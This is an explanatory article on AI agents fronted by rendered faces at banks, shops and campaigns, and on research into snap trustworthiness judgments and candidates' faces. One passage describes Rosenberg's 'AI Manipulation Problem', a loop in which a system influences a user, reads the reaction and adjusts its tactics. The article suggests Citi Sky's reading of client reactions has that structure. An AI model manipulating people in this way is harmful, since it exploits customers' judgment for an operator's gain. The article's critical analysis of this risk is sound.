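# Trustworthy-looking faces on AI agents and the risk of manipulation

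## What an avatar-fronted AI agent is and why its face might matter

An avatar-fronted AI agent is an AI system that converses with people through a computer-generated face or body, usually with a synthetic voice. Banks, online shops, governments and political campaigns have begun to use them for work that clerks, sales staff and advisers used to do in person. The organisation that deploys the agent picks its face. That choice may matter because people judge how trustworthy a stranger looks in a fraction of a second, and researchers have linked those judgments to votes, loans and transfers of money. An organisation might therefore use a well-chosen face to win trust that its conduct does not justify. Whether and how well this works is an empirical question, and much of the relevant research used still photographs of people rather than talking software.

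Citi Sky is one such agent. Citi (2026) unveiled it on 22 April 2026 as an "AI-powered member of the Citi Wealth team" and planned to offer it in stages, from that summer, to US clients of its Citigold service. Clients ask about their portfolios aloud, in English or Spanish, and a human-looking figure answers in real time. Joe Bonanno, head of wealth intelligence at Citi, told the trade publication Banking Dive that the bank's research on giving clients something to see was "overwhelmingly positive". Clients who dislike the avatar can switch it off and type. The system also takes in video of the client, so it can interpret a client's reaction to news about a holding and offer reassurance. Citi's wealth unit manages about $1 trillion, and its clients keep another $5 trillion elsewhere. Bonanno said the bank wants "cross-sell, up-sell and retention of clients".

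An avatar-fronted agent runs on several separate pieces of software. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, writes the replies. A speech synthesiser turns them into a voice, and a renderer draws the face and moves its lips, eyes and head in time with the sound. The operator, in this case Citi, chooses all of these and sets the agent's instructions and goals. Citi Sky combines Google's Gemini models with real-time avatar technology from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

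Because the pieces are separate, an operator can replace the face and leave every word unchanged. Bonanno told Banking Dive that software compares each answer with Citi's policies, screens it for bias and matches it to the client's goals, and that human advisers tested whether the answers agreed with what they would have said themselves. These safeguards check the content of the answers, so they would give the same results if Citi used a different face.

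### Deployments in banking, commerce and politics

The German bank Commerzbank (2025) announced an assistant named Ava in April 2025 and gave it the likeness of an actress. Ava answers questions about accounts and cards in the bank's app, and it can also order a new credit card, block an existing one or change a spending limit during a conversation. Microsoft, which supplies the technology, reports in a promotional article, *Commerzbank AG fuels 30,000 monthly conversations with Foundry Agent Service* (2025), that by November 2025 Ava was handling more than 30,000 conversations a month and resolving about 75% of requests without human help.

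The Singaporean bank OCBC (2026) presented two avatars, Wendy and Wayne, on 1 July 2026. They discuss investments with customers by voice or text, and the bank expects the app to encourage customers to invest more through OCBC. Ang (2026) reported in *OCBC rolls out its ‘avatar banking’ platform with ‘Wendy’ and ‘Wayne’* that the bank had modelled both on members of its staff and would begin with fifty users. At OCBC, as at Citi, the avatar gives financial guidance on behalf of a firm that earns more when the customer buys more, a conflict of interest that human advisers at banks also have.

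Chinese shopping platforms use avatars to sell to large audiences. On 15 June 2025, a digital double of Luo Yonghao, a celebrity livestream seller, hosted a broadcast of more than six hours on the technology company Baidu's platform. TechNode's *Luo Yonghao’s digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025) reported sales of over 55 million yuan ($7.66 million), and sales in several product categories reportedly exceeded those from Luo's own appearance in May. The World Internet Conference's *Script-driven multimodal collaboration hyper-realistic digital human technology* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 digital humans have been made with Baidu's technology. It also reports that the technology cut the cost of starting a broadcast by 80% and raised conversion, the share of viewers who buy, by 31%. Neither sales figure isolates the effect of a face, because Luo was already famous and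 Baidu's system also writes the script and synthesises the voice.

Political campaigns tried avatars earlier and more clumsily. Jason Palmer used them heavily in his winning campaign for the 2024 Democratic presidential primary in American Samoa, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). Later that year, two challengers to Congressman Don Beyer had an avatar stand in for him at a debate he had declined to join. Schneier on Security considers some of these uses publicity stunts.

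### How a rendered face differs from a person's own

The operator of an AI agent can choose the agent's face, while a human adviser can do little to change the shape of their own. The operator can cast an actress, as Commerzbank did, model the face on an employee, or use an image generator to create a face that belongs to no real person. It can then use an effective face in every conversation at once, whereas an unusually reassuring human adviser is limited to their own working hours.

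An operator can also easily change or reuse an agent's face. Albania's government used the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha for Diella, a chatbot on its public services portal, and in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella a "minister" charged with tackling corruption in public procurement. The Statesman's *Albania’s first ‘AI minister’ may soon have to go ‘faceless’* reports that Bisha's contract ran only to the end of 2025 and that she has gone to court. Her case suggests that an operator still needs a real person's consent to use their likeness, a constraint that an invented face mostly removes.

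The most important difference is probably that operators can test faces on users. An operator can assign customers at random to one of two faces, hold everything else constant and count how many accept an offer. Suppose 20% accept with one face and 21% with the other. By the standard formula, the operator needs about 25,600 conversations per face for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the 5% significance level. An agent with Ava's reported traffic would supply them in under two months. The operator can then keep the face that sells more, without having a theory of faces or intending to deceive anyone. OCBC describes "rapid, low-cost experimentation" as its general approach to new features, although its announcement mentions no experiments on faces.

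### Trustworthiness, persuasion and manipulation

Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy a face looks, which researchers usually measure by averaging many people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Actual trustworthiness is how honestly or reliably the person or system behind the face behaves. The operator of an AI agent with a rendered face can choose the face and the behaviour independently. The same friendly face can be given to an agent that recommends the cheapest suitable fund or to one that steers customers towards the highest fees. An operator selling bad advice has at least as much reason as an honest operator to choose a trustworthy-looking face, so the face alone gives customers no good evidence about the advice.

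*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) defines persuasion as the process of creating or modifying emotions, cognitions or behaviours. This broad definition covers a clear explanation of fees as well as a flattering lie. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment rather than by giving reasons.

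The argument that a trustworthy-looking face can manipulate starts from how people process messages. Vonschallen and colleagues review an influential psychological theory of this, the elaboration likelihood model. In the model, people who are motivated and able to think a message through take a "central route" and weigh its arguments. People who lack the motivation or the ability take a "peripheral route" and rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness. A face chosen because it looks trustworthy is one such cue. It adds no reason to buy the fund, it acts on an impression the customer never decided to form, and the operator chose it for that effect.

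Some psychologists would not accept the division into routes. A rival theory, the unimodel, treats arguments and surface cues alike as evidence that a person uses in a single process of inference. On that view, a face does not bypass the judgment of a customer who relies on it. But the operator can still be accused of manipulation, because it has supplied evidence that it knows to be worthless. Under either theory, the objection depends on the difference between how trustworthy the face looks and how the system behaves.

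Defenders of the practice can reply that businesses have always done this. Television stations choose newsreaders partly for their looks, shops hire personable sales staff, and advertisers pay actors with kind faces to recommend insurance they may never have bought. Few people call a bank manipulative for putting a pleasant employee at the front desk. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and prominent critic of conversational advertising, disputes the comparison. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he calls an agent's persona "merely a façade" from which users still infer values and trustworthiness, and he argues that dealings with human salespeople involve nothing equivalent. He reports no experiment on this point, and he overstates the contrast, since the actor in the insurance advertisement is a façade in much the same sense.

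Rosenberg is more convincing on what happens after the face appears. He defines the "AI Manipulation Problem" as a loop in which a system tries to influence a user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. A salesperson can do this too, but only with one customer at a time and with the same face, while an actor in a recorded advertisement cannot do it at all. Citi Sky's reading of client reactions has the structure of such a loop, and whether it is used to help the client or to make a sale depends on the goal the operator sets.

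The comparison with human sellers therefore justifies some practices better than others. Giving an agent a pleasant face is ordinary marketing. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when an operator chooses the face by measuring how much trust or money it brings in, and when customers rely on that trust instead of making checks they otherwise would. Bonanno's account explains why Citi wanted a face, but not how the bank chose this one.

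### The path from a face to a decision

A face that changes nobody's behaviour may still be an attempt at manipulation, but it does little harm. For the choice of face to do damage, four things have to happen:

1. The face shifts an impression. People find the agent more trustworthy than they would have found the same agent with another face, or with none.
2. The impression shifts a decision. People who think better of the agent go on to buy, vote, lend or disclose something they otherwise would not have.
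3. The shift survives a conversation. The first impression still counts after several minutes in which the agent has given good or bad answers.
4. The person does not correct for it. They know, or could know, that the face is artificial and chosen by an interested party, and they fail to discount it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A laboratory study in which people rate photographs can show that faces change impressions without showing whether anyone would move their savings as a result. Price, habit and relatives' advice also influence decisions when real money is at stake. A conversation supplies information that a photograph lacks, and text chatbots can persuade people without a face, so an agent's words may have much more influence than its appearance. Vonschallen and colleagues note that attitudes formed by the peripheral route tend to be more temporary, which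 gives some reason to expect first impressions to fade. However, it is hard for customers to correct for a face's effect because they have to know which way it pushed them and roughly how far.

### How to read the size of an effect

Imagine that raters give one face a mean trustworthiness of 4.0 on the scale from 1 to 7 and another face 4.4. The difference is 0.4 points, and whether that is a lot depends on how much the ratings vary. The standard deviation measures this variation: it is, roughly, the typical distance of a rating from the mean. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a measure known as Cohen's d:

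d = (mean rating of the second face − mean rating of the first face) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 1 point, d is 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random rating of the second face is higher than a random rating of the first about 61% of the time. If there were no difference, it would be 50%.

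The size of d also depends on which standard deviation a study uses. Individual ratings vary more than the average ratings of different faces, because people disagree a good deal about any one face. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the averages have one of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 points gives a d of 0.27 with the first and 0.8 with the second.

Studies of decisions usually report percentage points instead. If the share of customers who accept an offer rises from 20% to 23%, the effect is 3 percentage points, but a company could truthfully call it a 15% increase in a press release. If the 31% rise in conversion claimed for Baidu's avatars is a relative increase, a shop where 2% of viewers buy would see that share rise to about 2.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points, or about 6,000 extra buyers per million viewers.

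An agent's persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people exposed to it and a comparison group. To isolate the effect of the face, the comparison group has to interact with the same agent, with the same words and voice but a different face or none.

The effects of the four steps multiply, so if any one fails entirely, the total is zero. As an example with invented figures, suppose a better-chosen face raises the mean rating by 0.4 points, and each extra point raises acceptance of an offer by 2 percentage points. Acceptance then rises by 0.8 percentage points. If half of that gain fades during the conversation, 0.4 percentage points remain, and if a quarter of customers correct for the face completely, 0.3 remain. That is 3,000 additional acceptances over a million conversations, or about 90 a month at Ava's reported volume.

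## How people judge trustworthiness from a face in a fraction of a second

Psychologists have stronger evidence that faces shape impressions than for any later step toward a decision. Much of it goes back to five experiments on how quickly people form impressions. In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people photographs of strangers for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second. Each experiment tested one trait: attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness. Willis and Todorov then compared these judgments with judgments of the same faces made without a time limit.

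Judgments made after seeing a face for 100 milliseconds correlated highly with unhurried judgments for all five traits. Guesses would not have correlated, so 100 milliseconds was long enough to form an impression. Showing the face for longer did not significantly increase the correlation for any trait.

When viewing time increased from 100 to 500 milliseconds, people's judgments became more negative, and they answered faster and felt more confident. From 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, the judgments hardly changed, but confidence rose again for some traits. Willis and Todorov suggested that additional time may simply boost confidence, though they also found that people who looked for longer distinguished more between a face's traits instead of rating it good or bad overall. Still, someone who looks at an avatar for a full second may mostly become more confident in an impression that the extra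 time has barely changed.

### Impressions after a thirtieth of a second

A picture leaves a brief trace in the visual system, so viewers can keep processing it after it vanishes from the screen. Later researchers therefore covered each face immediately with a mask, a meaningless pattern that cuts this processing short. In *Facial first impressions of partner preference traits*, South Palomares and Young (2017) used masks with everyday photographs from the internet, which varied in pose, age and expression. Thirty students rated faces of the opposite sex after seeing them for 33, 100 or 500 milliseconds. The shortest exposure is two frames on an ordinary computer screen.

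South Palomares and Young correlated each student's ratings with the average ratings of people who had looked for as long as they liked. For trustworthiness, the correlation was reliably above zero even when students saw the face for only 33 milliseconds. Across the traits tested, the correlation improved modestly at 100 milliseconds and no further at 500. In an earlier masked experiment they describe, by Todorov, Pakrashi and Oosterhof (2009), agreement with unhurried judgments was present at 33 milliseconds and improved up to 167. In their 2015 review, *Social Attributions from Faces*, Todorov, Olivola and colleagues concluded that people can form an impression in 34 milliseconds and that it stops changing after about 200. These figures come from people who were watching a screen and expecting to judge a face, so a customer reading an account balance may take longer to notice the avatar.

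People seem to register trustworthiness even when nobody asks them to judge it. *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* (Qi and He, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers flashed six faces a second and varied the faces' trustworthiness in a one-second cycle. Electrodes on the viewers' scalps picked up brain activity with the same rhythm.

Such speed leaves little time to inspect a face feature by feature. *The obligatory nature of holistic processing of faces in social judgments* (Todorov, Loehr and Oosterhof, 2010) reports experiments with composite faces, which join half of one face to half of another. Participants had to judge one half and ignore the other, but they rated it more favourably when the other half looked trustworthy than when it looked untrustworthy. The effect shrank substantially when the experimenters turned the faces upside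 down or misaligned the halves, both of which make it harder to see the halves as one face.

When the composites appeared for only 33 to 100 milliseconds, participants could not judge the halves separately. They rated a trustworthy half joined to an untrustworthy one about the same as an untrustworthy half joined to a trustworthy one. With longer exposures, the half they had been told to judge began to influence their ratings more. Participants who were not told to focus on a particular part did not show this difference, even with more time. People can therefore discount an irrelevant part of a face to some extent, but only when they have more than a tenth of a second and know which part to judge.

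### Why some neutral faces look trustworthy

*The functional basis of face evaluation* (Oosterhof and Todorov, 2008) is the most influential account of what people see in a face. The researchers first asked 55 people to describe faces with neutral expressions in their own words, and sorted more than 1,100 descriptions into traits. Another 327 people then rated the same faces on the 14 most common traits and on dominance. Raters agreed too little on two of these 15 traits, so the researchers dropped them and kept 13.

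Ratings of different traits are correlated, so a face that looks caring usually looks responsible too. Oosterhof and Todorov used principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises many correlated ratings in a few scores while preserving as much of the variation between faces as possible. The first score captured 63.3% of the variation and the second 18.3%. They called the first score valence, because every favourable trait raised it and every unfavourable trait lowered it, and they called the second dominance. They interpreted valence as a judgement of whether a stranger intends harm, and dominance as a judgement of whether the stranger is able to inflict it. A face that looks both untrustworthy and dominant looks threatening.

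Trustworthiness turned out to be almost the same as valence. Even when Oosterhof and Todorov left trustworthiness ratings out of the analysis, those ratings correlated at 0.92 with the valence score. So an experiment on "trustworthy" faces is largely an experiment on faces that make a good impression generally. An avatar that looks trustworthy will probably also seem responsible and caring, and a researcher who finds that it sells more funds will have difficulty telling which of these impressions caused the increase.

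To find out which features make a face look trustworthy, Oosterhof and Todorov generated 300 neutral faces with a computer model built from three-dimensional scans and had people rate them. From the ratings they calculated a trait direction, the direction in the model's coordinates along which perceived trustworthiness rises fastest. They then moved new faces far along it both ways and had nineteen people sort the results by emotion. These people called the faces in the middle neutral, those at the untrustworthy extreme angry and those at the trustworthy extreme happy. Neither the model nor the original raters had been given information about emotion, so the neutral faces must already have resembled these expressions, though much more weakly.

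Oosterhof and Todorov explain this as overgeneralisation. An angry expression is useful evidence of what a person may do in the next few moments, so it helps to notice it quickly. But people also see anger in someone whose brows happen to sit low or whose mouth turns down at rest. They mistake the shape of the face for a passing expression, then treat that expression as a sign of lasting character. Marini, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) write in *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* that a neutral face typically looks trustworthy if it has high, surprised-looking eyebrows and an upturned mouth, and less trustworthy if its eyebrows resemble an angry person's.

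Dominance depended more on features that suggest physical strength. Faces at the dominant extreme looked masculine and mature, and those at the submissive extreme looked feminine and baby-faced. The features linked to dominance and trustworthiness overlap, however, and in intact faces a baby-faced look also went with trustworthiness.

People were better at telling faces apart at the untrustworthy end of the scale than at the trustworthy end, even though the physical differences were equal. An operator would therefore probably gain more from avoiding an untrustworthy-looking face than from perfecting one that already looks pleasant.

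The computer-generated faces in this work varied little in age, so the analysis could not detect age as a cue, as Todorov and colleagues acknowledge in their review. They describe a later study in which Sutherland and colleagues used varied internet photographs and needed a third dimension, youthfulness and attractiveness, to account for the ratings. In those photographs, older faces looked less attractive, but they looked more trustworthy if they were feminine.

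Over and Cook offer another explanation besides overgeneralisation. They give a larger role to cultural learning, in which people pick up links between faces and character from their society. If they are right, impressions should differ more between societies than if everyone were misreading the same expressions of anger and happiness.

### Whether the pattern holds around the world

Early support for the two dimensions came from Western participants. Two studies of Chinese raters also found a valence dimension, but their second dimension was related to intelligence rather than dominance. In *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (2021), Jones and colleagues repeated Oosterhof and Todorov's rating study with 11,570 participants in 41 countries, grouped into 11 regions.

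With the original method of analysis, the main pattern appeared in ten of the 11 regions. In Eastern Europe, the exception, dominance ratings correlated at 0.60 with the first component, above the 0.5 limit the researchers had set in advance, so the two dimensions were not clearly separate. Nine regions also produced a small third component, related mainly to how unhappy or weird a face looked.

That method forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated. When Jones and colleagues used a method that allows them to correlate, the model held up much less well. They found more than two factors in every region, although the same method gave two when applied to Oosterhof and Todorov's own data. Researchers still have to decide which method suits the theory better. The choice matters less for trustworthiness than for the full model, since trustworthiness correlated with the first component at 0.83 or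 more in every region in the original analysis.

This result concerns how traits go together. In both Kenya and Norway, a face that local people find trustworthy is also one they find caring, but Kenyans and Norwegians could still disagree about which faces those are. The analysis did not measure whether people in different countries agree on which faces look trustworthy, which a bank would need to know to use a single avatar in forty countries.

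### Agreement between people

Researchers often report that people agree strongly about which faces look trustworthy. According to a review by Todorov and colleagues, even children of three or four share adults' impressions to a degree. But the figures for agreement usually describe averages over many raters. In the study by Jones and colleagues, 263 people in the United States and Canada rated trustworthiness, and their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.984, so another group of that size should produce nearly the same averages. By the standard formula, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.19 between two individual raters, compared with about 0.33 for attractiveness.

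Both numbers are compatible because individual tastes cancel out when averaged over enough people. An operator with a million customers cares about the average, and a well-chosen face should reliably score higher on trustworthiness, though any one customer may find it off-putting.

Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency in each person's own ratings. Marini and colleagues had people rate two faces in a row. When people saw the first face for one second, their ratings of the second moved towards the rating of the first, and when they saw it for nine seconds, their ratings moved away. These shifts were tiny, at most 0.04 and 0.08 points respectively on a scale from 1 to 7. The one-second shift was larger, at 0.22 points, when both pictures were versions of the same person.

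### Whether the impressions are accurate

Agreement about which faces look trustworthy does little to help customers, because the shared impressions are mostly incorrect. Sutherland and Young (2022) conclude in a review that impressions of traits from faces have at best limited accuracy, and Over and Cook call them rarely accurate. Marini and colleagues write that trustworthiness impressions do not reliably reflect how trustworthy people are.

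Other researchers have reported above-chance accuracy in judging hidden characteristics from faces, including political orientation and criminal behaviour. Todorov and colleagues argue in their review that many of these studies failed to control for visible characteristics. In their clearest example, people shown pairs of photographs of rival American politicians picked out the Republican 56% of the time, reliably better than chance. But Republican candidates are more often male, white and older than their Democratic rivals. When the analysis covered only rivals of the same gender and ethnicity who were less than 25 years apart in age, accuracy fell to 50.7%, so most of the apparent skill at reading faces came from knowledge of demographics.

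Some of the more favourable evidence on trustworthiness itself comes from the trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner, who may keep it or return some. Some researchers have found that players can detect trustworthy partners from a photograph better than chance, even after seeing it for only 100 milliseconds. At 33 milliseconds players did no better than chance, although people in other experiments had already formed an impression by then. If both results are right, people begin to trust or distrust a face before they have taken in whatever useful information it contains.

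Beating chance is also a low standard, as Todorov and colleagues point out, because people usually have better information than a face. Suppose that 90% of a bank's advisers are honest and that a customer can classify any adviser correctly from a photograph 56% of the time. The customer would be right 90% of the time by trusting every adviser, whereas judging by faces would lower that to 56% and lead the customer to turn away many honest advisers.

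The dispute over whether these judgments are weakly accurate hardly matters for an AI agent with an avatar, because the operator chooses the face separately from the behaviour. A human face might conceivably carry some trace of its owner's character, for example in habitual expressions. If customers have learned to rely on faces for that reason, the habit will mislead them with an avatar.

### Different pictures of the same person

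Most of the early studies used one photograph per person and treated the rating as a fact about that person's face. Todorov and Porter challenged this in *Misleading First Impressions* (2014) by collecting ratings of several photographs of each person. For a range of traits, ratings varied at least as much between images of the same person as between different people. They also found that people preferred different images for different purposes, such as a dating profile or a political campaign, and that the choice of image could bias viewers who saw it for only 40 milliseconds.

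This casts doubt on the idea that people can read character from photographs. If a woman looks honest in one picture and shifty in another, at least one of those impressions is wrong. It also helps explain the wide range of ratings in other studies. The mean trustworthiness ratings of South Palomares and Young's everyday photographs ran from 1.80 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, and some of that spread must come from expression, angle and lighting rather than from the people.

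An operator therefore chooses an agent's pose and expression as well as its identity. Commerzbank gave its assistant Ava the likeness of an actress, but that left open how Ava would hold her head or how much she would smile while waiting for a question. Customers soon forget an unflattering photograph of a human adviser once they meet the adviser in person, whereas a rendered face can keep its most flattering angle for the whole conversation.

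### Faces that move

Nearly all of the experiments described so far used still pictures, whereas an avatar blinks, nods and talks. Todorov and colleagues describe work by Gill and colleagues in which facial movements that signal trustworthiness, dominance or attractiveness overrode the impressions given by fixed features. That would make an avatar's animation at least as important as its design, and ratings of a still portrait may poorly predict how people respond once the face moves.

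Qi and He studied live faces using data that another team had recorded from 24 participants playing a deception game in pairs. One player saw a number on a card while the other, the observer, watched the player's face over a webcam for three seconds. The player then reported a number, sometimes falsely, and the observer decided from the face alone whether to believe it. Each observer did this 484 times, with points at stake.

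The observers were right 49.82% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and they did not improve over the session. Seeing a real, moving face therefore gave them no usable information about honesty. But the study tested whether people can spot a particular lie, and someone could fail at that and still be able to judge which partners are dishonest in general.

Meanwhile, electrodes recorded the observers' brain activity. Qi and He compared trials on which observers believed the player with trials on which they did not. The balance of activity between the left and right sides of the brain differed between the two, especially from about 800 milliseconds after the face appeared until the end of the three seconds. They take this as evidence that people keep evaluating a live face long after the fraction of a second they need to judge a photograph. This interpretation is plausible,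 but it rests on 23 completed recordings, and the activity may partly reflect observers deciding about the number rather than evaluating the face. The experiment also did not vary how long the face was visible, so it cannot show whether an observer's first impression changed.

*The effects of facial expressions on judgments of others* (Ueda and Yoshikawa, 2022) provides behavioural evidence that a longer look can matter. Students looked for either half a second or five seconds at photographs of two people facing each other. One group of 40 was asked whose side they would want to be on. After half a second, they chose a happy face over a neutral one 66% of the time and over an angry one 78% of the time. After five seconds, the figures fell to 52% and 50%, so the smile no longer made a difference. Separate groups who judged which person was more trustworthy or more attractive showed the same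 pattern.

After five seconds, the students still relied on appearance. Their choices now correlated with the personality that people had attributed to the same individuals from photographs with a neutral expression. They were apparently judging the underlying face rather than the smile, but the face is no better as evidence. This suggests that an avatar's fixed smile may lose its effect within seconds, while the shape of its face keeps some influence. But the photographs showed people who were dealing with each other, and a face that smiles at the viewer may work differently.

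The faces in these experiments never talked to the people judging them, so the experiments don't show what a customer will think of an avatar after discussing a pension with it for ten minutes.

### How far behaviour corrects a first impression

The social psychologist Solomon Asch wrote in 1946 that we cannot help forming a view of a person, but that later observations "may enrich or upset our view". Later experiments support both claims. Todorov and colleagues report in their review that knowledge about a person has large effects on how people evaluate the person's face. Viewers who see a photograph next to a single description of something the person did automatically associate the corresponding trait with the face.

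People usually correct their first impression of a face only partly, even when they have better information. In investment games, players who could see a partner's past behaviour relied less on the partner's face, but they still sent more money to partners who looked trustworthy, even though only the past behaviour was useful. In experiments that paired photographs of defendants with evidence from a case, people were more willing to convict defendants who looked untrustworthy, even on less evidence.

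Participants in these experiments could correct a first impression fairly easily, because they received clear, relevant information before they decided. A bank's customers may need years to find out whether a fund was a good choice, and even then they will have trouble separating poor advice from a bad market. Their first impression could therefore last much longer than it does in a game that shows a partner's record on the screen. Advice about a blocked card is easier to judge, since the customer knows within minutes whether it worked.

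People can also apply what they learn about one face to others that resemble it. Todorov and colleagues describe experiments by Verosky and Todorov in which participants learned to associate certain faces with good or bad behaviour, then evaluated new faces that subtly resembled them. Participants judged the new faces partly by the behaviour they associated with the familiar ones, even when they had been told to ignore the resemblance and were busy with another task. This causes unfair treatment of people who happen to look like someone else. An operator of AI agents could use this effect by giving a new agent some of the facial features of one that customers already trust, or avoid it by replacing the face of an agent whose advice has disappointed them.

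## How candidates' faces relate to votes

Elections let researchers test whether impressions of faces are related to real decisions. Voters choose between known candidates, the results are public, and people who have never heard of the candidates can judge their photographs. In many countries, candidates who make a better impression in these tests also tend to win more votes. These findings are of limited use to a campaign that wants a trustworthy-looking AI agent, because the best-known American studies found that looking competent predicted results, and the faces in them belonged to the people running for office.

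### What the judgments predicted

In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of black-and-white head shots and asked which person looked more competent. Each pair showed the winner and the runner-up in a race for the US Senate or House of Representatives. According to Princeton University, 843 of its students took part across all the experiments. The researchers discarded a student's answer if the student recognised either face.

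Ballew and Todorov (2007), in *Predicting political elections from rapid and unreflective face judgments*, repeated the test with races for state governor and varied how long students saw the faces. They also collected judgments two weeks before the 2006 elections. The table gives the share of races won by the candidate who looked more competent to the students. Guessing would give 50%.

| Races | Viewing time | Correctly predicted |
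|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2000–2004 (95 races) | Unlimited | 71.6% |
| House, 2002 and 2004 (600 races) | Unlimited | 66.8% |
| Senate, 2000–2004, candidates of the same sex and race | 1 second | 67.6% |
| Governors, 1995–2002 (89 races) | 0.1 seconds | 59.6% |
| Governors, 1995–2002 (89 races) | 0.25 seconds | 68.5% |
| Governors, 1995–2002 (89 races) | Unlimited | 62.9% |
| Governors, 2006 (35 races) | Unlimited | 68.6% |
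| Senate, 2006 (29 races) | Unlimited | 72.4% |

A longer look at the faces of candidates for governor did not reliably help students pick the winner, since the differences in accuracy between viewing times were within the range of chance. Careful thought seemed to lower accuracy. When Ballew and Todorov told students to think hard and make a good choice, the students took longer and picked winners less often than students who had seen the faces for a quarter of a second.

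These percentages describe a group's majority view. The average student chose the winner of a governor's race only 57% of the time, and the group did better because individual quirks cancelled out. A baseline of 50% is also low, because incumbents won 89% of the House races and 74% of the Senate races in the 2005 study. Someone who always picked the incumbent would have been right more often than the students.

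Faces also mattered much less in real elections than in hypothetical ones. When Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues asked students to vote on the photographs alone, the votes correlated at 0.83 with other students' competence judgments. Those judgments correlated at 0.56 with the margins in the real elections, where voters also knew the candidates' parties and had seen a campaign. In races for governor, competence judgments correlated at only 0.27 with vote share and so accounted for about 7% of its variation.

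### Competence and trustworthiness

To find out whether students were simply choosing the nicer face, Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues had them judge the 2002 Senate candidates on seven traits. The judgments fell into three groups: competence, intelligence and leadership; honesty and trustworthiness; and likeability and charisma. The competence group correlated at 0.58 with the difference in votes. The correlations for the trust group (−0.09) and the likeability group (−0.17) were not distinguishable from zero.

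Candidates who looked more honest than their opponents had no detectable advantage. But the test covered only about 30 races, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The data are compatible with a true correlation between looking trustworthy and votes of anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.3.

The separation between the traits is also a little surprising, because Oosterhof and Todorov found that strangers who are judged favourably on one trait are mostly judged favourably on others. One possible reason is that nearly all politicians try to look pleasant in their official portraits, so they differ less in how warm they look. Another is that students compared two people directly instead of rating one face at a time.

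Voters may want different traits in a senator than in a stranger. In a related survey, 143 people rated how important 13 traits are in someone seeking public office, and competence came first, averaging 6.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. The preferred face can also depend on circumstances. Ballew and Todorov describe an experiment in which Little and colleagues used faces that differed in shape as George W. Bush's and John Kerry's do, but that participants could not recognise. Participants preferred the Bush version as a leader in wartime and the Kerry version in peacetime.

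These results support the general claim that impressions of a face are correlated with important decisions, but not the more specific claim that a face designed to look trustworthy wins votes.

### Why a prediction is not an effect

The students' judgments could match election results even if no voter cared about faces. Suppose a party challenges 100 sitting members of Congress and wins half of the 50 competitive seats but none of the 50 safe ones. The party recruits more carefully where it has a chance, so its challenger looks more competent than the incumbent in 30 of the competitive seats but only 15 of the safe ones. If voters ignore faces, the more competent-looking candidate still wins 25 of the competitive races and 35 of the safe ones, so picking that candidate every time would identify the winner in 60% of the races.

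Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, measured how competent 972 congressional candidates looked and found that in more competitive races, the party that did not hold the seat tended to run more competent-looking candidates. After they controlled for competitiveness and voters' party loyalties, a Senate challenger's face still shifted the vote by about 4 percentage points among independents and 1 to 3 points among partisans. The challenger's face did not decide the winner in any of the 99 Senate elections they examined. They published a corrigendum in 2010, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the link between competitiveness and candidates' faces is a problem for every study that only compares face ratings with election results.

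The photographs could also skew the results. Incumbents have had more practice at posing and can afford better photographers, and a student may find a face competent because it is vaguely familiar from the news. Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues therefore also collected judgments of age, attractiveness and familiarity. When they analyzed these together with competence, only competence significantly predicted the difference in votes.

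In the Senate races, the more competent-looking candidate won 72.9% of the races that incumbents won and 66.7% of those that incumbents lost. If students had only been sensing who already held office, they would have done worse than chance in the second group. Ballew and Todorov found a similar pattern for governors. Incumbency is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although few incumbents lost.

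Campaign money is harder to separate from appearance. Lenz and Lawson (2011) report in *Looking the Part* that in the 2006 Senate races, a candidate's advantage in looks correlated at 0.59 with their advantage in spending. Well-funded candidates may buy better portraits, and donors may give more to candidates who look like senators. If donors do, appearance wins votes partly by attracting money, and a researcher who adjusts for spending will underestimate its effect.

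News coverage could also link candidates' looks to their votes. *Do campaign posters trigger voting based on looks?* (Herrmann and Shikano, 2020) reviews evidence that attractive politicians in Israel, the United States and Germany get more coverage, and sometimes more favourable coverage. Voters who follow the news would then hear more good things about these politicians, and could favour the better-looking candidate even if they voted only on what they had heard.

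### Who responds to a candidate's face

Lenz and Lawson looked for a pattern that most of these rival explanations would not produce. If people use a candidate's face as a substitute for information, the face should matter most to those who know little about politics but see the candidates often. They combined Ballew and Todorov's ratings of the 2006 candidates with a national survey that asked people how they intended to vote, tested their political knowledge and recorded how much television they watched. Each analysis covered about 10,000 people.

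The pattern appeared among the least informed quarter of voters. In races for governor, when 10 percentage points more of the student judges found a candidate the more competent-looking of the two, that candidate's vote share was 1.1 points higher among poorly informed voters who watched little television and 3.2 points higher among those who watched a lot. In Senate races, the figures were 4.0 and 5.5 points.

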